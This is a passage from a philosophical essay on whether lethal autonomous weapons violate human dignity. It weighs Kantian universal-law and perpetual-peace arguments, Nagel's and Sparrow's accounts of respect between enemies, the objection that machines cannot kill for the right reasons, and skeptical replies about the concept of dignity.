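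Suppose two armies each lose a hundred soldiers a day when soldiers do all the fighting. If both switch to machines, each might lose only sixty, because fewer people are near the front, and both would achieve their purpose of sparing soldiers. Or each might lose a hundred and thirty, because the machines are so good at finding people. Even then, an army that gave up its machines while the enemy kept theirs might lose a hundred and fifty. Keeping the machines would still spare soldiers compared with giving them up alone, although both armies would be worse off than before they had machines. The lying promise is different, because if everyone lied to get loans, the lie would get the borrower no money.

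A formula makes it easier to see which reasons survive. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, hold that a plan passes only if the following is true:

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )

C(a) stands for agent *a*'s reasons, and A(a) for the act. The part beginning with ∀x supposes that everyone with those reasons acts in the same way. P means that this is physically possible, and ◇ means that the agent can rationally believe so. Hooker and Kim apply the formula to a man who steals a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would put its watches under glass and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails the test.

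The state might plan to use machines because its soldiers would die if they did the fighting and machines can take their place. Both reasons could still hold if every army used machines, so the plan passes the test. If the state is also acting because the enemy has no such machines, the plan fails just as the theft does. Many governments probably do want autonomous weapons partly for the advantage. But a plan to buy longer-range guns for the advantage fails in the same way, even if the guns are not autonomous.

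The result changes again if the state wants its soldiers to be safe, and not only to lose fewer of them. The state is then like Olson's job candidate, because it wills a world in which machines hunt the people it wants to protect. But this seemingly strong Kantian argument against autonomous weapons also counts against ordinary soldiering. Olson's result depends on the candidate wanting to keep the job *securely*, and an army that shoots enemy soldiers on sight to keep its own soldiers secure also wills a world in which the enemy does the same.

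Defence against aggression is a purpose that does better on the universal-law test. *Kant's Spies* (Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez, 2025) sets out the philosopher Brian Orend's argument that everyone could adopt a rule of using the force they need to resist an attack on their rights. Resistance still has a point if everyone resists aggression. But the rule does not specify a weapon, so a defender could follow it with rifles or autonomous munitions.

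### Would a state have its own people killed this way?

The state also has to will that its own soldiers die when an enemy's software finds a match. The rule fails the test only if it conflicts with something that any state must will, so it is not enough that many people would find this unbearable to think about.

A leader who never goes near the front can will almost any rule about soldiers. Ulgen quotes Kant's requirement that whoever makes universal laws must also be subject to them, and Kant thought that citizens should have to consent to a war. The state should therefore consider the rule from the infantryman's position. It could then hardly will that machines keep attacking soldiers who have surrendered, since any soldier may need to surrender, or that nobody be able to stop the machines once the war is over. These are serious limits, but they concern what the machine does and whether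 people can stop it. If a state already accepts that unseen gunners may shell its soldiers, it is harder to see why it could not also accept that a machine may choose which of them to attack while they are still fighting.

If critics did find a conflict within the will, it might not justify the ban that many of them want, because such a conflict produces the looser kind of duty, like the duty to help others. States would then have to keep human decisions about killing in some situations but could leave others to machines, which is closer to regulation than to a ban.

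### Missiles and snipers

Two other policies show how far the test singles out machines that kill people. The first is the maxim behind ship defences such as the Phalanx gun: "To protect my crew, I will let machines choose which incoming missiles to shoot down." If every navy adopts it, crews everywhere are safer. Attackers may respond by firing more missiles at once, but shooting down a missile does not put another crew in danger. The second leaves the choice to a human: "To spare my soldiers, I will have snipers kill enemies from hiding." The table shows what happens to three possible purposes when every army adopts each policy.

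| Purpose | Machines that choose which soldiers to kill | Snipers | Machines that shoot down missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose fewer people than by giving up the policy alone | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Keep my own people safe | Fails | Fails | Survives |
| Gain an advantage over the enemy | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Autonomous missile defences do better on the universal-law test than killing soldiers by machine or by sniper, so autonomy alone does not make a policy fail. Machine killing and sniping get the same results throughout, so a critic who uses the test to condemn machine killing has to condemn sniping too.

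### How much belongs in the maxim

So far, changing a maxim's wording, for example from "spare" to "keep safe", has changed the verdict. This dependence on wording is the standard objection to the universal-law test. Singh imagines a maxim of lying for easy money that applies only to someone named John Doe. So few people have that name that lenders would go on lending, and the maxim passes. A state could narrow its maxim in the same way by resolving to use its machines only against one enemy, in one valley, in March.

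A maxim can also be too vague. Olson points out that a murderer could truthfully say she is destroying a collection of cells, and a maxim of doing that might pass. A general who says he is "neutralising threats with a precision system" describes his act about as vaguely. Critics can also word a maxim unfairly. "I will let a thing that cannot value life hand out death" is phrased so that people will reject it before applying the test.

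Hooker and Kim reply that a maxim must be as general as the agent's real reasons. Suppose an ambulance driver, late for a meeting with his boss, turns on the siren to get through traffic. If his maxim covers only meetings with bosses in heavy traffic, it passes the test, because ambulance drivers are rarely in that position. But he would do the same if he were late to collect his children, so his real reason is that being on time is important. If every driver used the siren for that reason, the city would crack down, and he could no longer get away with it.

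To find the real maxim, then, we can remove details and ask whether the agent would still act. If the state would also use its machines in April or in the next valley, the month and the place do not belong in its maxim. If it would use them even though they saved no soldiers, because they cost less than a battalion, then saving soldiers was not its purpose.

Some narrow maxims state a person's real reason for acting. In their 2019 article, Hooker and Kim discuss the office workers in Amsterdam who told the police they did not know where Anne Frank's family was. They lied to avoid giving the family away. They could still achieve that purpose even if everyone with the same reason lied and the police stopped believing them, so the lie passes the test.

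Honesty does not solve the whole problem, because a man might sincerely believe that being called John Doe entitles him to lie. Kantians can reply that a name is morally irrelevant, but they then need an account of which circumstances are relevant, and Singh admits that her system lacks one. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent tailoring. But Olson, citing O'Neill and Barbara Herman, thinks the test may still depend on moral judgement about how to describe an act.

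A commander who uses an autonomous weapon may honestly be acting on the maxim "I will attack lawful targets with whatever works best", because he would have used a mortar if it had been handier. That maxim covers every weapon, so we learn nothing specific to autonomous weapons by testing it. A critic has to insist that "by machine" belongs in the maxim, as "by poison" presumably would. That may be right, but the critic then needs to show that it matters morally who or what picks the victim. The dignity objection was supposed to establish this, and the universal-law test cannot, because we have to answer that question before we know which maxim to test.

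### Methods that make peace impossible

Kant also made an argument against particular methods of war that depends less on the wording of a maxim. The sixth preliminary article of *Toward Perpetual Peace* forbids a state at war from doing anything that would make mutual trust impossible afterwards. His examples are using assassins and poisoners, breaking the terms of a surrender and inciting treason in the enemy's state. He required states to stop using these methods at once, though he allowed them to abolish standing armies gradually.

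Kant's reason was that no court has authority over states, so in a war neither side can prove the other wrong. The war can end in an agreement only if each side has some confidence in the other's character. Without it, the war becomes one of extermination, and perpetual peace will come only "in the vast burial ground of the human race". Kant also expected such methods to continue after the war and spoil the peace.

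Kant returned to the subject in section 57 of the *Doctrine of Right*, which first appeared in February 1797, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy*. There he allows a state to defend itself by any means that do not make its subjects unfit to be citizens. It may not use them as spies or to spread false reports, and it may not use anyone as an assassin or poisoner. In the translation that Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez quote, he suggests that assassins might include "so-called snipers, who lie in wait to ambush individuals". The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in *Kant and the Law of War*, treats preserving a future peace as central to Kant's view of how states must fight.

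The ban on these methods also gives the universal-law test a goal it lacked, one that every state must will. On Kant's view, that goal is to leave the lawless condition that exists between states. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez argue on his behalf that if every state used spies whenever it needed them, none could count on the others to settle disputes by law. If machine killing had the same effect, a state could not consistently will that everyone practise it.

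There are reasons to think it would. The munition over the wood lies in wait for individuals, much as Kant's snipers did, and it has no character for an enemy to have confidence in. Ulgen argues that trust concerns what people claim and do, and that "trusting" a machine only means relying on it to work. The enemy therefore has to trust the people who built and launched the machine, and the machine makes that harder. If it kills someone an hour after a ceasefire, those people can blame a fault, and the other side may be unable to tell whether they are lying. Kant's fear about what happens after the war also seems apt, since a government with cheap machines that recognise faces could go on killing its enemies in peacetime without recruiting an assassin.

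On the other side, an autonomous weapon on a battlefield need not rely on deceit, as poisoners and many assassins do when they approach victims who believe they are harmless. Kant also held that a policy is unjust if it can succeed only in secret. Spying fails that test, as Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez note, but a state can announce that it has autonomous weapons and may even want its enemies to know. A state that uses machines also turns fewer of its subjects into snipers, which ought to count in the machines' favour if sniping makes people unfit to be citizens. And a machine that follows rules might keep a truce better than frightened or vengeful soldiers. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, goes much further, defending the delegation of making and enforcing law to machines, including by implication the law of war.

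Kant's own examples are a reason to be careful about deciding in advance which methods destroy trust. He included spying, assassination and sniping. But Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez argue that spying can build trust, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in their arms treaties not to interfere with each other's monitoring. They think assassination is harder to defend, and cite research suggesting that Israel's targeted killings drove out the moderate Palestinian positions that a peace would need. Armies used snipers in both world wars, yet France and Germany have been at peace since 1945.

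The effect of autonomous weapons on trust probably depends on how armies build and use them. If a munition stops after an hour, responds to a recall signal and keeps a record of what it attacked, the enemy has something to check. If an army releases munitions for weeks without a radio link, nobody can call them off when the war ends, and even with a link, the jamming that makes such weapons attractive would block a recall signal. Landmines, which armies have long used, are simpler weapons with the same defect, and they go on killing people for decades after governments have made peace.

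## Respect between enemies, and whether the machine or the commander kills

Neither of Kant's tests explains why it should matter who or what selects the victim of a lawful attack. It may matter because fighting is a relationship between people, in which an attacker owes his enemy something even while trying to kill him. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel developed this idea without machines in mind, and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, later applied it to autonomous weapons.

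### What enemies owe each other

In *War and Massacre*, written about American conduct in Vietnam, Nagel (1972) contrasts two ways of thinking about moral limits in war. Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences and may accept a massacre if enough good comes of it, while absolutists consider what they are doing to people and refuse to commit murder whatever the gain. An absolutist who is not a pacifist must then explain why he may machine-gun an enemy soldier.

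Nagel argues that hostile treatment of a person must be justified by something about that person. He finds the same rule in ordinary quarrels. If a taxi driver overcharges you, you can dispute the fare, but mocking his accent or flattening a tyre would be out of place because neither has anything to do with the quarrel. In war, a soldier who machine-guns a man throwing grenades at him is responding to the grenades. If the soldier shot the man's wife and children to distract him, he would be attacking people who pose no threat to get at someone who does.

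The principle behind these cases is that whatever we do intentionally to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject". It should express an attitude to him, not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise himself as its object. Nagel admits this statement is rough and tentatively connects it with whether the attacker could justify the attack to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet could say to his enemy, "It's either you or me", but nobody could tell the victims of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government a reason to surrender. Nagel uses the phrase "a purely bureaucratic operation" for an attack that nothing about the victim explains.

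The principle restricts weapons as well as targets. Nagel condemns flamethrowers, napalm and bullets that expand in the body, because they do far more to a man than is needed to stop him fighting. He allows that extreme circumstances might leave someone no choice but to do a terrible thing, but thinks doing it would still not be all right.

The case of the infantryman resting in the wood, killed by a circling munition because he fits a stored signature, is a mixed one for Nagel. The munition attacks him because he is carrying a rifle, which is close to what makes him an enemy, and it does not burn or maim him. Nagel does not require him to be guilty, since even a conscript driving a tank "with the profoundest regrets" is a proper target. But the software has no attitude to anyone, so any attitude the killing expresses toward the infantryman must be someone else's.

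How much this matters depends on which part of Nagel's principle one stresses. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, think Nagel was concerned mainly with why the victim is a target. On that reading, an attack respects its victim if it responds to something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and a sophisticated weapon could be as selective about this as a soldier. Sparrow instead stresses how the attacker relates to the victim.

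### How Sparrow applies the idea to machines

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, first dismisses an easier objection. He thinks machines may come to tell military targets from civilian ones reliably in some settings, such as attacks on submarines, aircraft or tanks within a defined "kill box", so he denies that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. His own argument is meant to hold even for an accurate machine:

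1. To apply the principle of distinction, an attacker has to treat the people he might kill as persons who may have a right not to be attacked.
2. Treating them this way means standing in a relation to them that only a moral agent can have.
3. An autonomous weapon is not a moral agent, and when it decides to attack, no person decides whether the target should live or die.
4. So the relation is missing, however accurate the attack.

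The main difficulty, which Sparrow raises himself, is that the third step treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is not a moral agent, we could equally regard it as a tool that one person uses to try to kill another, and look for the relation between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. The officer does not know who they will be, but a missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away seldom knows that either, and a mine's victim is not determined until somebody steps on it. If those weapons are compatible with respect, not knowing who the victim will be cannot rule out respect. Sparrow adds that the comparison might instead make people more uneasy about missiles and mines.

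Sparrow has a second argument for the case in which the weapon is only the officer's means of killing. What counts as respect depends partly on convention, as it does with the humane treatment of prisoners. Sparrow believes that most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin. The officer would then stand in a relation to the infantryman after all, but a disrespectful one. Defenders of the weapons reply that a missile causes the same death whether a pilot or a machine fires it. Sparrow answers that an officer who sends out an autonomous aircraft is launching the aircraft, not a missile, so the aircraft is the weapon we have to judge.

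Skerker and colleagues doubt that convention can make a weapon evil in itself if the weapon does no gratuitous harm. Poison gas and napalm are considered evil because they cause gratuitous suffering, which a robot need not do. Sparrow can reply that the rule against mutilating corpses matters even though the dead do not suffer. But an army loses nothing by obeying that rule, whereas giving up an effective weapon may lead to more deaths. Sparrow also admits that his argument would no longer hold if revulsion at robots faded with familiarity, as it did with artillery and submarines, though he expects outrage to grow. He calls the argument from convention "(much) weaker than critics of these systems might prefer", but strong enough to support a treaty.

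J. L. M. Brand, who wants a categorical ban, tries to give the argument a firmer basis. Brand holds that *jus in bello* consists of duties that bind people who can recognise one another as subject to them. A soldier who spares a surrendering man acknowledges a claim that the soldier could make himself if their positions were reversed. A machine cannot acknowledge such a claim, and it has none of its own for its target to acknowledge. Brand concludes that humans and autonomous weapons cannot fight each other under the existing principles. The argument does not depend on predictions about what future machines will be able to do, which is an advantage.

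However, the infantryman and the officer who launched the munition do recognise each other in Brand's sense. Each may attack the other, each must accept the other's surrender, and the same law binds both. A shell cannot reciprocate either, and nobody thinks the gunner's duties disappear when he fires one. Brand's argument works only if the munition has taken the officer's place as the infantryman's opponent, which is the question Sparrow left open. (Whether an officer who runs no risk keeps his right to kill is a different matter.)

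### One soldier and four weapons

Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves (2016), in a reply also called *Robots and Respect*, think Sparrow conceded too little and call the distinction he draws between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". If weapons that armies already use express no more respect than a robot does, a lack of respect cannot show that the robot is worse. This is easier to assess if only the weapon changes. Suppose the infantryman dies in one of four ways: a sniper shoots him, artillery shells the map square he is in, he steps on a mine, or the munition dives on him.

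| Weapon | Who chose him | When | Knowing what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sniper's rifle | The sniper | Seconds before he died | That a man with a rifle was resting there and not surrendering |
| Artillery fired at a map square | Nobody; an officer chose the square | Minutes before | That a scout had reported soldiers in the wood |
| Mine | Nobody; engineers chose the path | Weeks or months before | That enemy patrols would probably use the path |
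| Autonomous munition | No person; an officer chose the wood, the hour and "anyone carrying a rifle", and software found the match | The officer up to an hour before, the software seconds before | The officer knew that enemy soldiers were probably in the wood; nobody saw the sensor readings |

Only the sniper judged this particular man. If respect requires such a judgment, the gunners and the engineers also fail to show respect, just as the mortar crew failed to meet the stricter version of Asaro's demand for a human decision. Jenkins and Purves are then right that the munition shares this problem with familiar weapons.

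The munition still differs from the shells in that it makes a further selection after the last human choice. Once the artillery officer has chosen the square, chance and physics determine whom the shells kill. If there are twenty soldiers in the wood, the munition's software may steer it at whichever of them gives the clearest signature. It is not obvious why the infantryman should mind dying because his signature was clear more than dying because he was sitting in the wrong place, even if the software's selection looks like choosing and we naturally feel that a person ought to have done it. The extra selection may also protect other people. The munition would pass over an unarmed medic sitting beside him, while the shells could easily kill them both.

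The mine is the least selective of the four weapons, but armies can use it with care. In *Robots as "Evil Means"?*, his rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, Sparrow (2016) mentions mines that protect a fixed installation in a marked area fenced to keep civilians out. An infantryman who climbs the fence can recognise that the mines are there to stop soldiers like him, so they satisfy one of Nagel's conditions better than a hidden sniper does. An army could similarly announce that autonomous weapons will attack armed people in a certain zone. The warning would come from people and address the soldiers who read it, even though a machine would carry out the threat.

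Jenkins and Purves also claim that if an army is permitted to send soldiers into a situation but expects autonomous weapons to kill fewer civilians, sending the weapons is consistent with respect. Doing so certainly respects the civilians, but according to Skerker and colleagues, Sparrow replies that sparing civilians does not settle whether using the weapons respects the people they kill. An army could take great care to protect bystanders and still treat enemy soldiers as vermin.

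The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* also looks beyond how people die. It responds to Paul Scharre, an American writer on military technology, who had pointed out that machines do not kill in fundamentally different ways from those the law already allows. The article argues that respect is something moral agents owe each other, so the problem is who does the killing. This is a fair response, but it does not distinguish autonomous weapons from artillery and mines unless the machine, and not the person who launched it, is the killer.

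### Who makes the decision

If an autonomous weapon decides to kill an infantryman, no person has judged that he may die. If the officer who launched it decides, he is doing roughly what a missile officer does, and it is hard to object to his act without also objecting to the missile officer's. Both sides tend to choose whichever description suits them. Sparrow notes that advocates of the weapons praise the machine's capacity for complex decisions and then call it merely a tool of the person who launched it. Critics are tempted to do the reverse, calling the weapon mindless when they discuss respect and then treating it as an independent agent when they discuss who killed the victim.

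Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that if an autonomous weapon is independent enough, we could not fairly blame the programmer, the officer or the machine itself when it commits an atrocity. On this view, an officer who cannot answer for the infantryman's death can hardly claim to have acknowledged the infantryman's humanity. But by 2016 Sparrow suspected that this argument needed a richer kind of autonomy than the one he assumed in his later work. He accepted that at least some of the weapons under development would probably have no agency and would simply transmit their commander's intention.

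Whether the machine or the officer kills is a matter of degree, because an officer's decision can cover more or less of what happens. A useful test is how much the officer could correctly say, before launching the weapon, about whom it will attack and why. That depends largely on how long the weapon searches, how large an area it covers, how broad a class of targets it attacks, and whether its software keeps learning.

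An hour of hunting is not very long, since a cruise missile takes more than an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres at the speed of an airliner. But the missile's target is usually a building or a base, and the officer's reason for attacking it will probably still hold when the missile arrives. His reason for attacking armed men in the wood might no longer hold after a fortnight, because their company may have left, refugees may have moved in and hired guards, or the two governments may have agreed a truce.

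The size of the area matters because it affects what the officer can know about the people in it. He may have good reason to think that everyone with a rifle in one small wood behind the front is an enemy soldier. A whole district will also contain police officers and farmers with guns, and Sparrow points out that in many war zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour. If the officer gives the same order for the district, he can no longer say that everyone it covers is an enemy.

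A class of targets can be broad because it covers many people or because it takes a lot of interpretation to apply. "Rocket launchers of this model" covers few things and leaves little to interpret. "Anyone carrying a rifle" covers far more people, but applying it still depends mainly on what they are holding. "Anyone preparing an attack" requires a judgement about what people intend. An officer who leaves that judgement to software has approved an interpretation without knowing what it will be.

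It matters whether the army froze the software before launch, because a weapon that keeps learning after activation may stop applying the description the officer approved. Sparrow regards machine learning as the clearest source of an uncertainty that remains even when a weapon works perfectly. He includes this uncertainty in his definition of an autonomous weapon, partly to exclude automatic systems like the Phalanx gun.

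These features add to one another. Suppose the officer sends one munition over the wood for an hour, with frozen software set to attack anyone carrying a rifle. He knows that about twenty enemy soldiers are there. He could tell the infantryman to his face, as Nagel would want, that one of them will probably die and that he is attacking because their company is holding up his advance. Now suppose he releases two hundred munitions over a district for two weeks, with software that keeps revising its criteria for hostile behaviour. This is very close to a bureaucratic operation, because he can say almost nothing about the people who will die except that a program will have rated them hostile.

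In the first case, the officer seems to be the one who kills the infantryman. In the second, he seems instead to have handed the decision over, though he is still to blame for doing so. No particular number of hours or square kilometres separates the two cases, which is one reason diplomats find meaningful human control hard to define.

The same features can count against older weapons. An army that lays mines and forgets about them, or shells a district for weeks without observing the results, has also approved deaths that it can neither foresee nor explain. Autonomous weapons make this easier to do on a large scale.

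### Whom a soldier allows to attack him

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins look for a difference in the permission to kill. Two of the three had called Sparrow's distinction illusory, and they now try to defend part of it. They argue that soldiers who enlist take on a role, and can be thought of as giving up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who obey the rules of war. In return, they gain permission to attack those soldiers. They keep the right against anyone else, so a terrorist who kills a soldier wrongs him. The three philosophers discuss only volunteers and leave conscripts for another occasion.

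Skerker and colleagues think a soldier can yield this right only to someone capable of having duties. Having duties requires understanding what a life is worth, which people learn from having plans of their own and knowing that they will die. A machine has neither, so a soldier cannot yield the right to a machine, and an enemy officer cannot pass his own permission on to one. They compare the enemy officer to an accountant whose client has let him read her financial papers but has not allowed him to send them to another firm.

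On this account, artillery and missiles are acceptable because a person does the targeting. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he can grasp the seriousness of what he is doing, and he knows that an enemy could do the same to him. Unlike the comparison of four weapons, this argument gives the critic a reason to object to the autonomous munition but not to the shells.

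The analogy with the accountant is open to question. The client might complain about the other firm because people there would read her papers. If the accountant had used a program to add up her receipts, she would have no complaint, even though the program "processed" her private information. To use the analogy against the munition, Skerker and colleagues have to show that the munition is more like the other firm than like the program.

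They concede a large part of a version of this objection. They agree that a weapon too simple to follow the moral rules of war is not an agent, and that the officer who uses it does the killing. Their argument applies only to future weapons that could follow those rules at least as well as soldiers do. Such a weapon might do so without any moral understanding, by making fewer mistakes about the facts and fewer errors of execution. They believe it would be enough of an agent for the officer to have outsourced the killing, but not enough of one to have permission to kill.

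Making fewer mistakes does not obviously give a weapon this in-between status. Better sensors make a missile more accurate, but nobody therefore thinks of it as a subcontractor. The argument also oddly implies that the munition over the wood would not wrong the infantryman in this way, while a much more discriminating successor would. Skerker and colleagues offer their account mainly to explain why so many people find these weapons repellent, and they say that it need not persuade anyone who rejects the moral equality of combatants. One of the three admits in a footnote to not feeling that it is worse to be killed by a robot than by a terrorist.

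### Killing for the right reasons

Jenkins and Purves had made another objection in 2015, together with the American philosopher Bradley Strawser, that machines cannot kill for the right reasons. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) presents it as one of a pair. The other objection is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules that a programmer could write down. The one about reasons is more ambitious, because it would apply even to a machine that always picked the targets a good soldier would pick:

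1. People who kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, or something like them, and probably consciousness.
3. A machine has none of these.
4. So a machine that kills does not kill for the right reasons, even when it kills the right people.

Augustine and Aquinas both cared about a soldier's state of mind as well as his conduct. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support the same view with the example of a man who enlists because he hates the enemy's ethnic group and wants to kill its members. He obeys every rule and attacks only lawful targets, but most people would still not want an army to send him to fight. A soldier who feels nothing about killing is troubling too, and they think a machine resembles him. They regard this as a serious reason against using autonomous weapons, but think a large enough improvement in conduct could outweigh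 it.

The second and third steps are open to dispute. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would need to interpret human blame and respond to it appropriately. Such a robot would behave as if it had learned from criticism, which is part of what we mean by responding to reasons. This behavior would not show that the robot understood the criticism, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would presumably say that it did not.

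A more damaging reply is that a machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either. Skerker and colleagues accept that the objection "cuts both ways", and that it would favour replacing soldiers with machines if most soldiers killed from evil motives. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) goes further, arguing that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On that view, the objection supports human soldiers only if we idealise them. It is unclear whether the absence of bad reasons should count for so much. A patient might prefer a nurse who usually cares about him to a device that can be neither caring nor spiteful. But that preference is about being looked after, and a soldier may have no similar preference about who or what shoots him.

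Skerker and colleagues try to avoid the problem by requiring only that a soldier have the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not he exercises it. But the man who enlisted out of hatred has that capacity. If it is enough to permit him to kill, the original argument loses one of its main supports, because his case can no longer be used to show what is wrong with the machine.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that a mine able to recognise combatants would be open to an objection that an ordinary mine escapes, because only the improved mine would choose whom to kill, and it would not do so for the right reasons. They add that the improved mine might still be better overall because it would spare civilians. Even so, the objection has the strange implication that a mine gains a moral defect by becoming able to spare civilians.

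The people who laid the mine had reasons even though the mine has none, and this suggests a simpler answer to the whole argument. Nobody objects that a sniper's rifle does not act for reasons, because the sniper does. Perhaps the officer's reasons for sending the munition are enough in the same way. A general reason can apply to someone the officer has never seen, which answers the objection that he had a reason to attack the soldiers in the wood but no reason to kill this particular infantryman. For example, a teacher who uses a machine to mark a multiple-choice exam has a reason for failing each student who falls below the pass mark, although she set the mark before reading any papers. If the officer has good reason to attack every armed enemy soldier in the wood, he has a reason to attack the infantryman.

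The officer's reason covers the people the munition kills only if the software picks them out by features that match that reason. If a boy walks through the wood carrying his dead father's rifle and the munition kills him, the officer's reason seemed to apply to him but didn't. The same is true if a shell kills him. The objection about reasons would be weakest against a machine that never made such mistakes, because the officer's reason would cover everyone it killed, yet that is the kind of machine the objection was designed to address.

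An important exception is a machine that never makes a mistake because it does the moral thinking itself. An officer who ordered it to attack whoever it would be right to attack would have a reason to trust the machine, but not the reasons that justify any particular death. He would be like a judge who signs whatever sentence a reliable colleague puts in front of him, and who has judged no one even if every sentence is just. An officer's reasons are therefore enough for a narrow order but become inadequate as the order becomes vaguer, because of much the same features that made it doubtful whether the decision was still his.

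The designers' reasons are not enough by themselves. According to Skerker and colleagues, Michael Robillard holds that an autonomous weapon makes no decisions and only carries out conditional orders that people wrote in advance, so the designers are responsible for the deaths it causes. Skerker and colleagues object that soldiers might then be entitled to kill a retired engineer over an aircraft he helped design thirty years earlier. This shows that designers are not combatants, but they may still have made part of the decision. There may have been no war and no enemy when they chose the examples used to train the software to recognise a rifle, so they could not have had a reason to attack the soldiers in the wood.

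Designers and officers could together have sufficient reasons to attack someone, but only if each knows enough about the other's part. The designers know how the software sorts people but may know nothing about the war, and the officer who knows the war may have only a rough idea of how the software works. Suppose the designers trained it to detect long metal objects in people's hands, but the officer believes it detects soldiers. If a surveyor carries a tripod through the wood, the munition may kill him, even though neither the designers nor the officer had a reason to attack a man with a tripod.

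## The case that machine killing need not violate dignity

Many philosophers doubt that machine killing violates anyone's dignity, for different reasons. Some think dignity is too vague or too recent an idea to support a ban. Some think a soldier loses nothing more by being killed by a machine than by a person. Others complain that nobody has found a property that all and only autonomous weapons have and that always offends dignity. Another argument is that human soldiers also kill people wrongly, and those people have dignity too, so anyone who cares about dignity might prefer a weapon that wrongly kills fewer people. These arguments do not all fit together, since anyone who thinks the word "dignity" is empty can hardly argue that dignity favours the machines.

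### A vague reason for a precise ban

Complaints about the word "dignity" are much older than autonomous weapons. Leonard Kahn, a philosopher at Loyola University New Orleans, collects several in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*. In the nineteenth century Arthur Schopenhauer called the "dignity of man" a shibboleth of "perplexed and empty-headed moralists". More recently the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept, and the psychologist Steven Pinker called it "squishy". The objection that the idea is vague is more serious than the objection that it is too recent, since Schopenhauer would hardly have attacked it unless moralists around him were already using it.

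Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, thinks the vagueness of "dignity" has been politically useful because, since 1948, it has allowed governments that agreed on little else to endorse the same principle. But that vagueness also makes dignity a poor premise for an argument. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, points out that people can appeal to dignity both for and against physician-assisted suicide. According to Sharkey, Birnbacher also objects to "inflationary" uses of the word, in which people ascribe dignity to the whole species, treat every immoral act as a violation of it, or use the word merely to express revulsion.

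The openness that Birnbacher finds in the idea of dignity also helps critics of autonomous weapons. He says that people have extended the idea over time to meet new threats, including new technology. Nobody had these weapons in mind in 1948, but that is therefore no reason to exclude them.

In *Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics*, the German moral theologian Bernhard Koch distinguishes formal from material dignity. Affirming dignity in the formal sense means saying that every human being has it, without saying what it consists in. A material definition says what it consists in, such as being created in God's image. Most people accept the formal claim, but every material definition relies on premises that some of them reject. Two governments could therefore both affirm dignity in the formal sense while one bans autonomous weapons and the other buys them, and neither would contradict itself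 until it said what dignity is.

In her ICRC blog article, Pop recommends that people in this debate stop using the word "dignity" until they agree on its meaning, because partisans can otherwise make it mean whatever suits them. That standard is too strict, since nobody needed an agreed definition of dignity to see that slavery violates it. A treaty also need not mention dignity to forbid weapons that select and attack people, so it could be precise even if the reason for it was not.

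But it is less clear that killing by machine violates dignity than that slavery does. People who believe in dignity and have thought hard about these weapons still disagree about them, so a critic of the weapons has to explain what dignity requires. The charge of vagueness refutes critics who only invoke the word, but not Asaro, Heyns and Ulgen, who do give such an explanation.

### What the victim loses

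Birnbacher ties each person's dignity to a short list of basic rights, which Sharkey summarizes as the rights not to suffer severe humiliation, to have a minimum of freedom, to receive help in severe need, to have a bearable quality of life, and not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends. When a circling munition kills the infantryman resting in the wood because he is carrying a rifle, it does not humiliate him in front of anyone. It ends his freedom and his life, but a mortar shell would do the same. It is hard to find a right on the list that he would lose if the munition killed him but not if a mortar shell did.

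The stronger complaint that Birnbacher grants to civilians is about living under such weapons, which they cannot predict and which often only one side has. He thinks the resulting dread could be severe enough to violate dignity, as torture does. But piloted drones can cause the same dread, and a well-behaved autonomous weapon might cause less of it. The complaint therefore does not depend on whether a human or a machine decides to fire.

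Saxton, whose 2016 paper Sharkey also discusses, denies that a weapon violates dignity "due solely to the weapon's autonomy". He thinks war compromises dignity whenever commanders sacrifice people for a military objective, whatever means they use. Sharkey finds his reasons for rejecting the dignity argument unclear. Like the critics, Saxton worries that autonomy could remove compassion from the battlefield and increase the moral distance between soldiers and their targets. He wants people to keep enough control to remain responsible, but does not want a ban.

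How someone dies may matter more to their dignity than what kills them. Koch observes that imprecise weapons have often left soldiers to die slowly and in misery, which most people would call degrading. If autonomous weapons killed instantly, they might be an improvement. T. X. Hammes, a military researcher, argues in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* that human killers often act out of fatigue, anger or prejudice, and that a death at their hands has no more dignity than a death by machine. Hammes wants the United States to field these weapons and his article is advocacy, but this is a good point. A soldier who shoots a prisoner out of hatred knows that the prisoner is human, but this knowledge does not make the death more dignified.

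Pop considers one way that being killed by a machine might wrong the victim more than being killed by a person. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that modern societies have tried to give everyone the high rank once reserved for the nobility. If dignity is rank, being killed by something of lower rank could be an insult. Pop replies that animals, bacteria and viruses would then violate our dignity when they kill us, which is hard to believe. She adds that most critics of autonomous weapons understand dignity as worth rather than rank, and that they would have to explain why an intelligent machine must rank below us.

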